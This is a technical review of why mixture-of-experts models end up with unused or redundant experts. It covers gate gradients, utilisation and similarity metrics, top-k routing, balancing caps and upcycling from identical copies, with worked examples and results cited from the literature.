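# Unused and redundant experts in mixture-of-experts models, and the regularisers meant to prevent them

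## What is a mixture of experts, and how can you tell that experts are unused or redundant?

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model made of several predictors, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each expert counts for each input. In language models, the gate is called a router. The experts usually share one design, such as a small neural network, and start training from different random weights. A mixture of experts is meant to break a hard problem into easier pieces, so that no single expert has to fit all of it. No one specifies these pieces in advance. The gate and experts learn together from the same examples, and this training may not produce a useful division of labour.

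The model dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues tested it in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* on a small speech problem. The task was to identify which of four vowels a speaker had said from two resonant frequencies of the voice, using measurements from 75 speakers. The vowels formed two overlapping pairs. Each expert could draw only one straight dividing line, and during training the experts moved towards one pair or the other. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended with a gate weight of practically zero on every input, so they were unused.

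### The gate and the two training objectives

For an input $x$ the gate computes a score $s_i(x)$ for each of the $n$ experts and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j(x)}}$$

The softmax weights add up to one and are always positive, so an "unused" expert in such a model is one whose weight has become negligible.

There are two ways to put the experts together. A blended prediction is a weighted sum of their outputs $o_i(x)$,

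$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,o_i(x),$$

and training reduces the squared distance between $\hat y$ and the target $y$. A mixture likelihood is a weighted sum of probability densities. Each expert's output becomes the centre of a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and training raises the probability that the whole mixture gives to the target:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,\mathcal N\!\left(y;\,o_i(x),\,\sigma^2 I\right),\qquad \text{loss}=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

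Jacobs and colleagues objected to the blended objective, which earlier systems had used, one of their own among them. Under it each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave over, so a change in one expert changes the error signal of all the rest, and the model tends to settle on solutions that need many experts for each case. The likelihood loosens this coupling through a quantity called the responsibility, the probability, once the target is known, that expert $i$ produced it:

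$$r_i(x,y)=\frac{p_i(x)\,e^{-\|y-o_i(x)\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j p_j(x)\,e^{-\|y-o_j(x)\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This is Bayes's rule. The gate weight is the expert's prior probability, the bell curve measures how well the expert predicted, and the responsibility is the posterior. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) computes the same posterior in the first half of each step of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures. That half assigns each data point to the experts in proportion to responsibility, and the second half improves the experts on the points assigned to them.

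Suppose two experts output −1 and +1, the gate gives each a weight of one half, $\sigma$ is 1, and the target is +1. The blend predicts 0, so its error is 1, and gradient descent pushes both experts upwards with equal force. This moves the expert that was already right past the target. Under the likelihood, the right expert has a responsibility of 0.88 but does not move, because its own error is zero. The wrong expert has a responsibility of 0.12 and is pulled weakly upwards. The contrast is greater with narrower bell curves. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) uses a $\sigma$ of 0.25 for a larger vowel task. With that value, the wrong expert's responsibility in this example would be about $10^{-14}$, and its output would stay practically unchanged.

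A model's output formula does not show which objective was used to train its experts. The mean of the mixture density is $\sum_i p_i(x)\,o_i(x)$, the same expression as the blend. Jacobs and colleagues trained their vowel classifiers on the likelihood, then scored them on this weighted average.

### Dense mixtures and top-k layers

A dense mixture computes every expert for every input. A sparse one saves computation with top-k routing: it computes only the $k$ experts with the highest gate scores and skips the others. In a language model each layer has a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, and the experts are parallel copies of that block with their own weights. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the layer's output for a token's internal vector $h$ as

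$$y=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\,E_i(h),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ its softmax weight. Some designs rescale the $k$ surviving weights so that they add up to one, as in the version that Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, sets out. Li also points to the price of the saving: an expert that the gate does not select gets no gradient from that token, and an unpopular expert may go untrained for a long time.

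A sparse layer is a blend because it adds up its experts' outputs. The result is an internal vector that later layers process, and the training data contain no correct value for it. Responsibility in the sense above therefore has no direct counterpart inside such a layer.

Dense mixtures are still used where the experts are few or need little compute. In self-driving research, models that forecast the movements of surrounding traffic commonly output a mixture of bell curves over future paths, which *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) describes as a de facto standard. Recommender systems also use dense gates, although *A Self-Supervised Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-behavior Recommendation* (2025) switched to a single expert at a time, partly because a soft gate must evaluate every expert for every pair of user and item. Sparse mixtures are used mainly in large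 language models, where the number of experts has grown quickly. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K2's successor has 896 experts and runs 16 of them for each token, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time.

### Two failures that need separate names

Experts are under-utilised when they receive almost no inputs or gate weight over the whole data set. Low weight on a single input is not enough to show this. *DD-MDN* (2026), which forecasts human movement with a mixture density network (a neural network that outputs the weights, means and variances of a mixture), drops the low-weight components for each input and rescales the rest, but a component that is superfluous for one pedestrian may be essential for the next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the extreme case, in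 which one expert receives every input, "module collapse", a term from earlier work on modular networks.

Expert agreement means that different experts give nearly the same output for the same input. It describes what the experts have learned, regardless of how the gate uses them.

A model can have unused experts without redundant ones, or the reverse. Suppose the task is to predict $y=|x|$ for $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, with two experts that can each draw one straight line. The ideal solution sends positive inputs to an expert that outputs $x$ and negative inputs to one that outputs $-x$. The table compares this solution with three bad ones.

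| What the gate does | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Share of inputs | Average gap between outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits inputs by sign | $x$ | $-x$ | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Splits inputs by sign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Sends all to expert 1 | 0.5 | $-x$ | 100 / 0 | 0.63 | 0.083 |
| Sends all to expert 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

In the second row, the gate uses the experts equally, but they are copies of each other, so deleting one would change nothing. In the third row, the experts differ, and expert 2 would be exactly right for half of the inputs, but the gate never selects it. All three bad solutions have the same error, so the loss does not distinguish them, even though the second needs better experts and the third needs a better gate.

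*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, separating how much each expert is used, which balancing controls, from what each expert learns. It proves that balanced use and specialisation are compatible, because tokens can be divided equally even among strongly differentiated experts. The proof does not establish whether training finds such a division.

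### Measuring use

The simplest measure counts the experts that receive any input at all. It is crude, because an expert chosen once in a million tokens counts as fully as one chosen half the time. Better measures start from the average gate weight of each expert over the data, $\bar p_i$. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, take the entropy of these averages,

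$$H_u=-\sum_i \bar p_i\log_2 \bar p_i,$$

which is 0 bits when one expert does everything and $\log_2 n$ bits when use is even. Candocia and colleagues use the effective number of experts,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \bar p_i^{\,2}},$$

which runs from 1 to $n$ and has the advantage that one can read it as a head count.

If four experts have average weights of 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, the squares of the weights are 0.49, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. Their sum is 0.54, so the effective number of experts is 1/0.54, or about 1.85. The entropy is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 + 0, or about 1.16 bits out of a possible 2. Three experts receive some weight, but by the effective number the gate is slightly more concentrated than one that divides its inputs evenly between two.

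Engineers who run sparse models on many chips tend to report the coefficient of variation instead, because the other experts have to wait for the busiest one. This is the standard deviation of the experts' loads divided by the mean load. When it is computed from the same shares as the effective number, the two are related by $n_{\text{eff}}=n/(1+CV^2)$. The coefficient is 1.08 in the example and would be 0 if the experts were used evenly. Candocia and colleagues point out a similar link between the effective number and the balancing penalty of the Switch Transformer, an early sparse language model. If each expert's share of inputs equals its average gate weight, that penalty is $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ up to a constant factor, which is 2.16 in the example, against a minimum of 1.

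"Effective number of experts" has a second definition in the literature, the exponential of the entropy. This gives 2.23 for the same four experts because entropy gives more weight to rarely used experts. *Beyond a Single Story* (2026), on recommendation from user reviews, applies this version to the gate for each attribute of an item, such as a hotel's rooms. The value rose from 1.51 with three experts to 2.39 with seven. This rise was undesirable because a value of 1 there means that an attribute has its own dedicated expert, whereas a value of 1 over a whole data set means collapse. From here on, this report uses the sum-of-squares definition over the whole data set.

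Averages also hide how the gate treats single inputs. The 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent could come from a gate that sends 70 per cent of inputs wholly to the first expert, 20 per cent wholly to the second and the rest to the third. They could equally come from a gate that ignores its input and returns those same four weights every time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add a second entropy, computed for each input and then averaged:

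$$H_s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}H\big(p(x_t)\big)$$

$H_s$ is 0 for the first gate and 1.16 bits for the second. The difference $H_u-H_s$ is the amount of information that the gate's choice of expert gives about the input, and it is zero for the second gate.

In their experiments, a plain mixture of 20 experts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an $H_u$ of 1.02 bits out of a possible 4.32, about what two evenly used experts would give, and an $H_s$ of 0.31. On handwritten digits, a five-expert mixture used only three of its experts in a first trial. In the later comparison, a plain five-expert mixture reached an $H_u$ of 2.17 bits out of a possible 2.32, so it must have used more than three experts, which can give at most 1.58. Under-utilisation can evidently occur in one training run and not in another on the same task, so a measurement from a single run is weak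 evidence about a method.

For sparse (top-k) layers, the effective number of experts should be calculated from the share of tokens that each expert actually processes, not from the average gate weights. If the gate returns 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on every token and the layer runs only the top expert, the average weights give an effective number of 2.9, even though a single expert processes every token.

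These figures do not show whether low use does harm, since a task with two natural parts may need only two experts. The vowel mixtures of Jacobs and colleagues classified 90 per cent of test cases correctly whether they began with four experts or eight. Nowlan and Hinton attributed part of their mixtures' good performance on new speakers to the idle experts, which often left fewer than half of the original parameters in use.

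### Measuring similarity

For agreement one has to run several experts on the same input and compare. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, define pairwise expert similarity as the mean cosine between the outputs of all pairs of experts,

$$C(x)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big),$$

averaged over many inputs. A cosine of 1 means that two output vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles. The measure requires every expert to run on every sampled token, including those the gate would have skipped, which raised the computation by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9 in their models. They preferred it to an older test, which removes the most-used experts and records how much performance drops, because that test needs a fresh pass over the validation data for every combination removed.

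They compared two ways of balancing language models with 32 experts per layer. Both kept all the experts in use throughout training, but in the larger model the lowest similarity they report was 0.024 with the standard penalty and 0.003 with their own. Counting active experts would not have revealed the difference. The difference is small, though, because even a similarity of 0.024 corresponds to nearly a right angle, far from the similarity of the copies in the table above.

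Cosine similarity ignores length, so when experts output a single number, any two positive predictions score 1, even 0.1 and 100. For small regression mixtures, a plain distance is better. Averaging the similarity over all inputs can also mislead, because it includes inputs for which the gate doesn't use one or both experts. Two experts may look different because they disagree on those inputs, even if they give the same answer wherever the gate uses them.

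### Two meanings of "multimodal"

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, and data are multimodal when the correct outputs for an input form several separate peaks. For example, a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight on, and both fit everything a forecaster can see. *DD-MDN* and *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* use this sense. Elsewhere in AI, "multimodal" refers to several kinds of data. Kimi (2026), in its launch announcement for Kimi K3, calls the model's architecture multimodal because it takes in text, images and video. Papers on mixtures use both senses, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues mean the second when they list "multi-modal problems" among the attractions of mixtures of experts. From here on, "multimodal" has the statistical meaning, and "mixed data types" means inputs of several kinds.

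How to interpret $H_s$ depends on whether the experts cover different inputs or different answers to the same input. The gate's weights depend only on the input. When different inputs call for different experts, as with the vowels, a good gate puts most of its weight on one expert for each input, so $H_s$ is low. When one input has two equally likely answers and a separate expert covers each, the correct weights are one half each, and $H_s$ should be one bit. A lower value on such inputs would mean that the mixture gives one of the two answers less than its true probability.

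## Why does the gate send most inputs to a few experts?

Training on the mixture likelihood raises an expert's gate weight on an input whenever that expert gives the target a higher density than the whole mixture does. It also corrects each expert in proportion to its responsibility, so an expert that already predicts well learns more from the example. These two effects make experts specialise, but they can also give an expert with a small early lead nearly all the gate weight.

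### The gate's gradient

Let $\mathcal N_j$ be the density that expert $j$ gives to the target. If one writes the softmax out in full, its denominator separates from the rest of the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log\sum_j e^{s_j}\mathcal N_j-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $s_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the weighted densities, which is its responsibility. The derivative of the second term is its softmax weight. Hence

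$$\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial s_i}=r_i-p_i.$$

Each update changes an expert's gate score by its responsibility minus its current weight, multiplied by the learning rate. Jacobs (2008) derives the same expression in *Mixtures-of-Experts* and points out that it is zero when the posterior probability (the responsibility) equals the prior (the weight). The changes sum to zero across the experts, so one expert's score can rise only if another's falls.

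Suppose two experts have equal weights and squared errors of 1 and 2, with a $\sigma$ of 1 and a learning rate of 1 for the gate. The bell curves give $e^{-1/2}=0.607$ and $e^{-1}=0.368$, so the responsibilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The first score rises by 0.12 and the second falls by 0.12, which changes the weights to 0.56 and 0.44. If the gate is trained on the same example again, with the experts' errors unchanged, the responsibilities become 0.68 and 0.32, because the higher weight enters Bayes's rule as a higher prior. The first score rises by another 0.12 and the second falls by another 0.12, which changes the weights to 0.62 and 0.38.

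This push has no natural stopping point short of full control. In log-odds, Bayes's rule for two experts is

$$\log\frac{r_1}{r_2}=\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}+\frac{\|y-o_2\|^2-\|y-o_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

As long as the first expert has the smaller error, its responsibility exceeds its weight, however large that weight already is. An expert that is slightly better on every input would therefore end up with almost all the weight. The second expert keeps a significant share only if it is better on some inputs, and it gets most of the weight on those inputs only if the gate can tell them from the rest.

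### How the favoured expert pulls ahead

The experts are learning at the same time. The gradient for an expert's output is its error multiplied by its responsibility:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial o_i}=\frac{r_i\,(y-o_i)}{\sigma^2}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first expert in the example closes 6.2 per cent of its distance to the target in the first step, and the second expert closes 3.8 per cent. The first expert's update usually improves its predictions on similar inputs too. It then gets a higher responsibility on those inputs, gains gate weight and learns still faster.

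The loop is weaker at first. The gate responds to the difference between the squared errors, and this difference shrinks slightly at the first step because the worse expert has more to correct (0.38 × 2 is more than 0.62 × 1). It starts to widen once the first expert's responsibility exceeds two thirds, which happens at the second step.

Jacobs and colleagues wanted the best-fitting expert to learn fastest. They compared the likelihood with a simpler loss, the average of the experts' squared errors weighted by the gate, $\sum_i p_i\|y-o_i\|^2$. The simpler loss scales each expert's update by its gate weight rather than its responsibility. If the weights are equal and every expert is more than one unit from the target, the simpler loss gives the best-fitting expert the smallest update and the likelihood gives it the largest. The likelihood performed better in their simulations. Scaling updates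 by responsibility gives the likelihood its advantage in dividing up a task, but also lets an expert that gains an early lead extend it.

An expert that has fallen far behind also recovers slowly. The gate's gradient can be rewritten as

$$r_i-p_i=p_i\left(\frac{\mathcal N_i}{\sum_j p_j\mathcal N_j}-1\right),$$

so the push on an expert's score is proportional to its current weight. If an expert gives the target twice the density that the whole mixture does, its score gets a push of 0.25 at a weight of 0.25, but only 0.01 at a weight of 0.01.

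In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) analysed the same effect for blended predictions. They proved that when there are two experts and the suppressed one has a steady advantage, its recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to its starting weight. An expert that starts at a weight of 0.001 therefore takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 0.01. Recovery can be much quicker with more experts, if the experts with the most weight are also those whose weights the loss would reduce most.

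Xu and colleagues also proved that no expert loses all its weight in a simplified model where all inputs share one target and each expert's output can move freely. The gradients vanish once the experts' combined output reaches the target, so the weights stop changing before any of them reaches zero. If the experts learn much more slowly than the gate, the weight can still concentrate heavily on a few of them first. Real experts have many targets and cannot fit them all, so their errors need not vanish in this way.

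They then tested whether suppressed experts recover in a six-layer language model with eight experts per layer, two active per token, and no balancing penalty. They lowered one expert's average gate weight to between 0.5 and 4 per cent, continued training for 1,024 steps, and recorded when the weight returned to 5 per cent. Recovery took 796 steps on average, counting runs that had not recovered as 1,024. Suppressed experts can evidently recover without a balancing penalty, but many took most of the 1,024 steps or longer.

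### Why top-k routing is harsher

In a dense mixture a neglected expert still gets a small gradient. In a top-k layer it can get none. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive the gradient for a layer that rescales the selected experts' weights to add up to one. If $C$ is the loss on a token, $h$ the token's internal vector and $y$ the layer's output, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j}=\begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_y C\cdot\big(E_j(h)-y\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ is selected}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

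For a selected expert, the formula measures whether moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. The model never computes an unselected expert's output, so it cannot make this comparison for that expert. The unselected expert's own weights get no gradient from the token either. An expert that is outside the top $k$ for every token can therefore be selected again only if the other experts' scores fall or if changes elsewhere in the model alter the token vectors.

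Some layers, such as the one in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), keep the original softmax weights without rescaling them. The score $s_j$ of an unselected expert $j$ then affects the output, because it is part of the softmax denominator. Raising it shrinks the whole output: $\partial y/\partial s_j=-g_j\,y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $s_j$ therefore depends on whether the output is too large or too small, not on what expert $j$ would have predicted.

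Rescaling causes a further problem when $k=1$. The single selected weight is always 1, so $y=E_j(h)$ and the gradient with respect to the router's scores is zero, even for the selected expert. Top-1 layers therefore need the unrescaled probability. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the router gets its gradient because the expert's output is multiplied by the probability of choosing that expert. The review also describes an early conjecture that $k$ had to be at least 2 so that training could compare experts on the same example. Later work found top-1 routing competitive, so this comparison is not necessary.

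In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, which experiments on language models built on the open OLMoE design, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) classify a starved expert as dead if it receives less than 1 per cent of an equal share of the tokens, and under-trained if it receives less than 25 per cent. With 64 experts and 8 active per token, an equal share is 12.5 per cent of tokens, so the thresholds are about 0.13 and 3.1 per cent. They count these experts separately because a layer can look balanced when judged by the load of its busiest expert, even if others receive almost nothing.

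### The vowel experiment of 1991

The vowel experiment of Jacobs and colleagues shows how starvation develops from a nearly symmetrical start. The data were recordings of men, women and children saying four vowels between an h and a d, including the overlapping pair in "heed" and "hid". Jacobs and colleagues trained on 50 speakers and tested on the other 25. They compared mixtures of four and eight experts with ordinary neural networks of 6 and 12 hidden units, which had roughly as many parameters. They trained each of the four models 25 times, stopping each run when the average squared error on the training set reached 0.08.

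| Model | Average passes through the data | Training cases correct | Test cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 4 experts | 1,124 | 88% | 90% |
| Mixture of 8 experts | 1,083 | 88% | 90% |
| Network, 6 hidden units | 2,209 | 88% | 90% |
| Network, 12 hidden units | 2,435 | 88% | 90% |

The gate began by giving all experts equal weight on every input. Each expert therefore received errors from all four vowels about equally, and all the experts' dividing lines moved towards the best line for a single expert handling every case. This fits the gradient above, since experts with similar errors have responsibilities close to their weights, so the gate's weights hardly change.

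The paths separated once some experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other. In the run that the paper plots, one of the eight experts moved to the boundary between the first pair of vowels. Two others moved together to the boundary between the second pair, then split to follow its slight curve with two straight pieces. The other five ended with almost no weight, leaving three active experts, where two or three was usual.

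Two or three straight lines are enough to separate these vowels, which explains how many experts remained in use. Which ones remained must have depended on their random starting weights, since all the experts had the same design. The unused experts did no visible harm, and the eight-expert mixture trained slightly faster than the four-expert one. However, the accuracy comparison is insensitive, because small changes in the boundaries did not alter which examples the models got wrong. All four systems therefore had the same accuracy.

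When a task has as many distinct parts as there are experts, all the experts can be used. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, Jordan and Jacobs trained four experts on 200 artificial descriptions of maple, poplar, oak and birch leaves. The experts were arranged in two pairs, with a gate for each pair and another gate above them. Each expert consistently specialised in one species. The five-expert mixture that used only three experts on handwritten digits is a less clear case, because ten digits don't divide in any obvious way into three or five parts.

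### A temporary cap on over-used experts

Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) explicitly described the self-reinforcing loop in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*. They stacked two layers of experts, each layer with its own gate, and found that ordinary gradient descent led to a poor solution. The gates gave more weight to the experts that did best on the first few examples, so those experts received more training and then still more weight, until they overpowered the others.

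Their remedy was a cap on each expert's running total. If $G_i(t)$ is the sum of expert $i$'s gate weights over the first $t$ training examples and $\bar G(t)$ is the average of these sums over the layer's experts, the rule is

$$g_i(x_t)=0\quad\text{if}\quad G_i(t)-\bar G(t)>m,$$

and the other weights are scaled up to add to one. The margin $m$ limits how far ahead an expert can get. Suppose a layer has four experts, $m$ is 10, and one expert takes all the weight from the start. Its lead over the average grows by 0.75 per example, so it reaches the cap after 14 examples. Each example that it sits out reduces the lead by only 0.25, so from then on it can take about one example in four, which is an equal share. After this phase, Eigen and colleagues removed the cap and trained the network further.

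They tested the method on handwritten digits shifted at random by up to four pixels in each direction, with four experts in each layer. The first layer divided the images by position and the second by digit, so the network used all 16 combinations of experts. They also trained a network on about a million short speech samples, with 4 experts in the first layer and 16 in the second, and it also used every combination.

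Accuracy improved much less clearly than expert use did. On the digits, a mixture in the second layer had a lower test error than a single second-layer expert in two of four network sizes (1.50 against 1.58 per cent, and 1.39 against 1.41) and a higher one in the other two (1.42 against 1.33, and 1.77 against 1.63). On speech the test errors were equal. Eigen and colleagues give no error for a two-layer network trained without the cap, so their results show that the experts can share the work, but not how much the cap improved accuracy. They also do not compare gate weights before and after removing the cap. This could have shown whether the cap was needed only to get past the unequal start, since the gate should then stay balanced without it.

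### A better expert, or one with a head start?

A gate can also concentrate its weight on a few experts when every expert is already trained. *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (Nabian and Choudhry, 2025) combines three pretrained models, DoMINO, X-MeshGraphNet and FigConvNet, that predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. Simulations of 500 car shapes supplied the correct values. At each point on the surface, the gate received the three predictions, and optionally the direction the surface faced, and returned a weight for each model. Only the gate was trained, so its weights could not make any of the models better or worse.

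When trained on prediction error alone, the gate gave nearly all the weight to DoMINO across almost the whole car. DoMINO was the best individual model for pressure, with a relative error of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for X-MeshGraphNet and 0.21 for FigConvNet. Nabian and Choudhry then added a term that rewards high entropy in the weights at each point. The resulting mixture had a pressure error of 0.08 and also beat each individual model on all three components of friction, so the weaker models did contain useful information.

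They report no error for the gate without the entropy term, so it is unclear how much its concentration increased the error. The entropy term does not make any new combination of experts available, so a higher training error without it would mean that training on error alone had failed to find better weights that the gate could have used. If the training error was just as low without the term, DoMINO's dominance was not due to a failure of training.

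In a further test, Nabian and Choudhry replaced FigConvNet's predictions with a second copy of DoMINO's. Without the entropy term, the gate gave the two identical inputs very different weights. They take this as a sign that the gate's scores were unreliable. The scores are a poor guide to which expert is better, but the uneven split does not harm the prediction, because when two experts give the same output, the blend depends only on the sum of their weights. Every split of that sum gives the same prediction error, so the split the gate learns depends on its initial parameters and the course of training. With the entropy term, the two copies got equal weights, as expected, because entropy is highest when identical experts share their total equally.

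The aerodynamics gate had a real difference in quality to respond to. When the experts train together with the gate, such a difference may itself be a product of the gate's earlier choices. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, separates the two influences in a model of two experts. The difference $\delta$ between their scores changes according to

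$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=a\tanh\frac{\delta}{2T}-\gamma\delta+b.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly selection reinforces an expert's score, $\gamma$ is the rate at which scores decay, $T$ is the softmax temperature (a higher value makes the weights more even), and $b$ is a lasting preference for the first expert that doesn't come from selection, for example because it suits the data better. When $b$ is zero, any early lead dies out if $a$ is less than $2\gamma T$. If $a$ is greater than $2\gamma T$, the balanced state is unstable and there are two stable states, each favouring a different expert.

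With $a=4$ and $\gamma=T=1$, the leading expert receives about 98 per cent of the inputs when there is no outside preference. If an outside preference of 1.0 then develops for the other expert, the leading expert still receives about 90 per cent. The load switches abruptly to the other expert only when the opposing preference exceeds about 1.07. Below that value, the load alone does not show whether the leading expert is better or merely got ahead first.

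The model is far simpler than a trained network. Kiselev also trained small mixtures with top-1 routing. A strong outside bias made one linear expert handle both halves of a task that needed two, and the error rose. Discrete selection in these mixtures could create dead regions that were practically irreversible, an effect the smooth equation does not capture.

A more direct test for a trained model is to run the experts that the gate did not choose. Yoon and colleagues did this in four open language models, using correct solutions that the models had written to mathematics problems. In the last expert layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, they took one token at a time and replaced the chosen set with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the solution's next token.

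For 79 per cent of tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered, because nearly every set gave the right token a very high probability. On the hardest 7 per cent, the gate's choice gave the right token an average probability of 40 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the best of the 33 sets. That gap overstates the gate's error, because picking the best set requires knowing the right token in advance. The ranking of the sets is better evidence. The gate's choice was among the top ten 37 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random choice, so on these tokens the gate's scores were little better than chance at picking out the useful experts.

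## Why do experts come to make the same predictions?

A gate can learn to give one expert more weight than another only where their predictions differ. Where all the experts make the same prediction, each one's responsibility equals its gate weight, so the gate's gradient is zero. Whether their predictions then diverge depends on the data each expert receives and on the small differences left by their random starting weights.

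### The symmetric trap

Suppose that every expert gives the same output for an input. They all give the target the same density $\mathcal N$, which cancels from Bayes's rule:

$$r_i=\frac{p_i\,\mathcal N}{\sum_j p_j\,\mathcal N}=p_i,\qquad r_i-p_i=0$$

The gate stops learning, but the experts may continue to learn. Each expert still gets a correction of $p_i(x)\,(y-o(x))/\sigma^2$, and if the gate's weights vary with the input, different experts get different corrections. In the earlier task of predicting $y=|x|$ with two straight lines, if both experts output 0.5 and the gate splits the inputs by sign, one expert learns only from positive inputs and the other only from negative ones, so their predictions differ after the next update.

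Training gets stuck when the gate also ignores the input. If both experts output 0.5, the best a single line can do, and the gate always gives each a weight of one half, the corrections average to zero over the data. Every gradient is therefore zero, even though a perfect solution exists.

This point is a saddle: the fit improves in some directions and worsens in others. Let the experts output $0.5+\varepsilon x$ and $0.5-\varepsilon x$, and let the gate's score for the first exceed its score for the second by $\delta x$. With a $\sigma$ of 1 and small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the average log-likelihood changes by about

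$$\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{24}-0.15\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Changing the gate alone ($\varepsilon=0$) has no effect on the fit, and changing the experts alone ($\delta=0$) makes it worse. The fit improves only when both change and $\delta$ is more than 3.6 times $\varepsilon$. The push away from the saddle is proportional to the existing differences, so nearly identical experts separate slowly. Exactly identical experts with equal gate weights would get the same update on every example and never separate.

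Experts first differ because their starting weights are random, although the experts in the 1991 vowel experiment still moved together at first. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) analyses how such differences grow. In its artificial data, each cluster has its own feature that reveals the label, and every example also contains a misleading feature from another cluster. The gate's weights start at zero and it uses random noise to pick one expert per example, so it chooses almost evenly at first. Chen and colleagues proved that experts with a cubic activation function specialise during this phase. Each becomes accurate on the cluster whose feature best matches its starting weights, and the gate then learns to route examples to the experts that specialise in their cluster.

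The slope of the cubic function, $3z^2$, is larger for a filter that already responds strongly to a feature, so that filter learns the feature faster. A linear filter's slope is the same whatever its weights, so early in training all linear experts move in nearly the same direction. In an experiment with four clusters and eight experts, Chen and colleagues measured how mixed each expert's inputs were, using an entropy that is 0 if each expert receives a single cluster and 1.39 if each receives all four equally. The entropy was 0.10 for nonlinear experts, which classified 99.5 per cent of test examples correctly, and 1.30 for linear ones, which reached 93.0 per cent. Linear experts can represent the correct rule for such data, so they did worse because of how they trained. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) contains a similar proof, in which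 the neuron best aligned with a task at the start begins to learn it while the others stay at a saddle point.

### Starting from exact copies

Engineers sometimes create identical experts on purpose. In "upcycling", they turn a trained dense language model into a sparse one by copying its feed-forward block into every expert and adding a randomly initialised router. If the layer rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to one, its output is initially the same whichever experts the router selects, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. The copies can still diverge because the router sends them different tokens, as *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) explains.

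This divergence can be too slow to be useful. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) converted a 1.5-billion-parameter model into one with eight experts per layer, two of them active, and trained it on 500 billion tokens. With experts that started as plain copies, the model averaged 37.4 on 12 language tasks. Adding random noise to half of the copied weights raised the average to 39.1, and replacing half of each expert's internal units with random ones raised it to 40.3.

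With a balancing penalty computed across all layers together, the plain copies also left most experts with little or no use, and the same two experts were mainly used throughout. Balancing each layer separately reduced this imbalance, but Nakamura and colleagues found no significant change in training loss or task scores. This would be expected if the little-used experts were still close to copies of the heavily used ones.

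Giving experts random weights makes them different, but it also erases what the original model had learned. In *Sparse Upcycling*, where the extra training was short, experts with random weights took a long time to catch up with copied ones. *SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared several starting points for a model that translates English speech into 15 languages, using limited training data. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, and higher is better.

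| Starting point of the experts | Difference between experts | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense model, no experts | – | 19.66 |
| Plain copies | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with noise | 2% | 18.36 |
| Copies with some units replaced | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| Small, distinct corrections to the original block | 88.02% | 22.24 |

Among the first three mixtures, those whose experts differed more scored higher, but all three did worse than the dense model. Shan and colleagues' own method beat the dense model and also changed the original model's outputs least. Its advantage over plain copies could therefore come from the experts' diversity, from preserving the original model, or from both.

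### Copies and cancelling errors

The symmetric trap exists under both training objectives. If the experts agree, changing the gate's weights cannot change a blended prediction either. But once the experts differ, the two objectives allow different kinds of redundancy.

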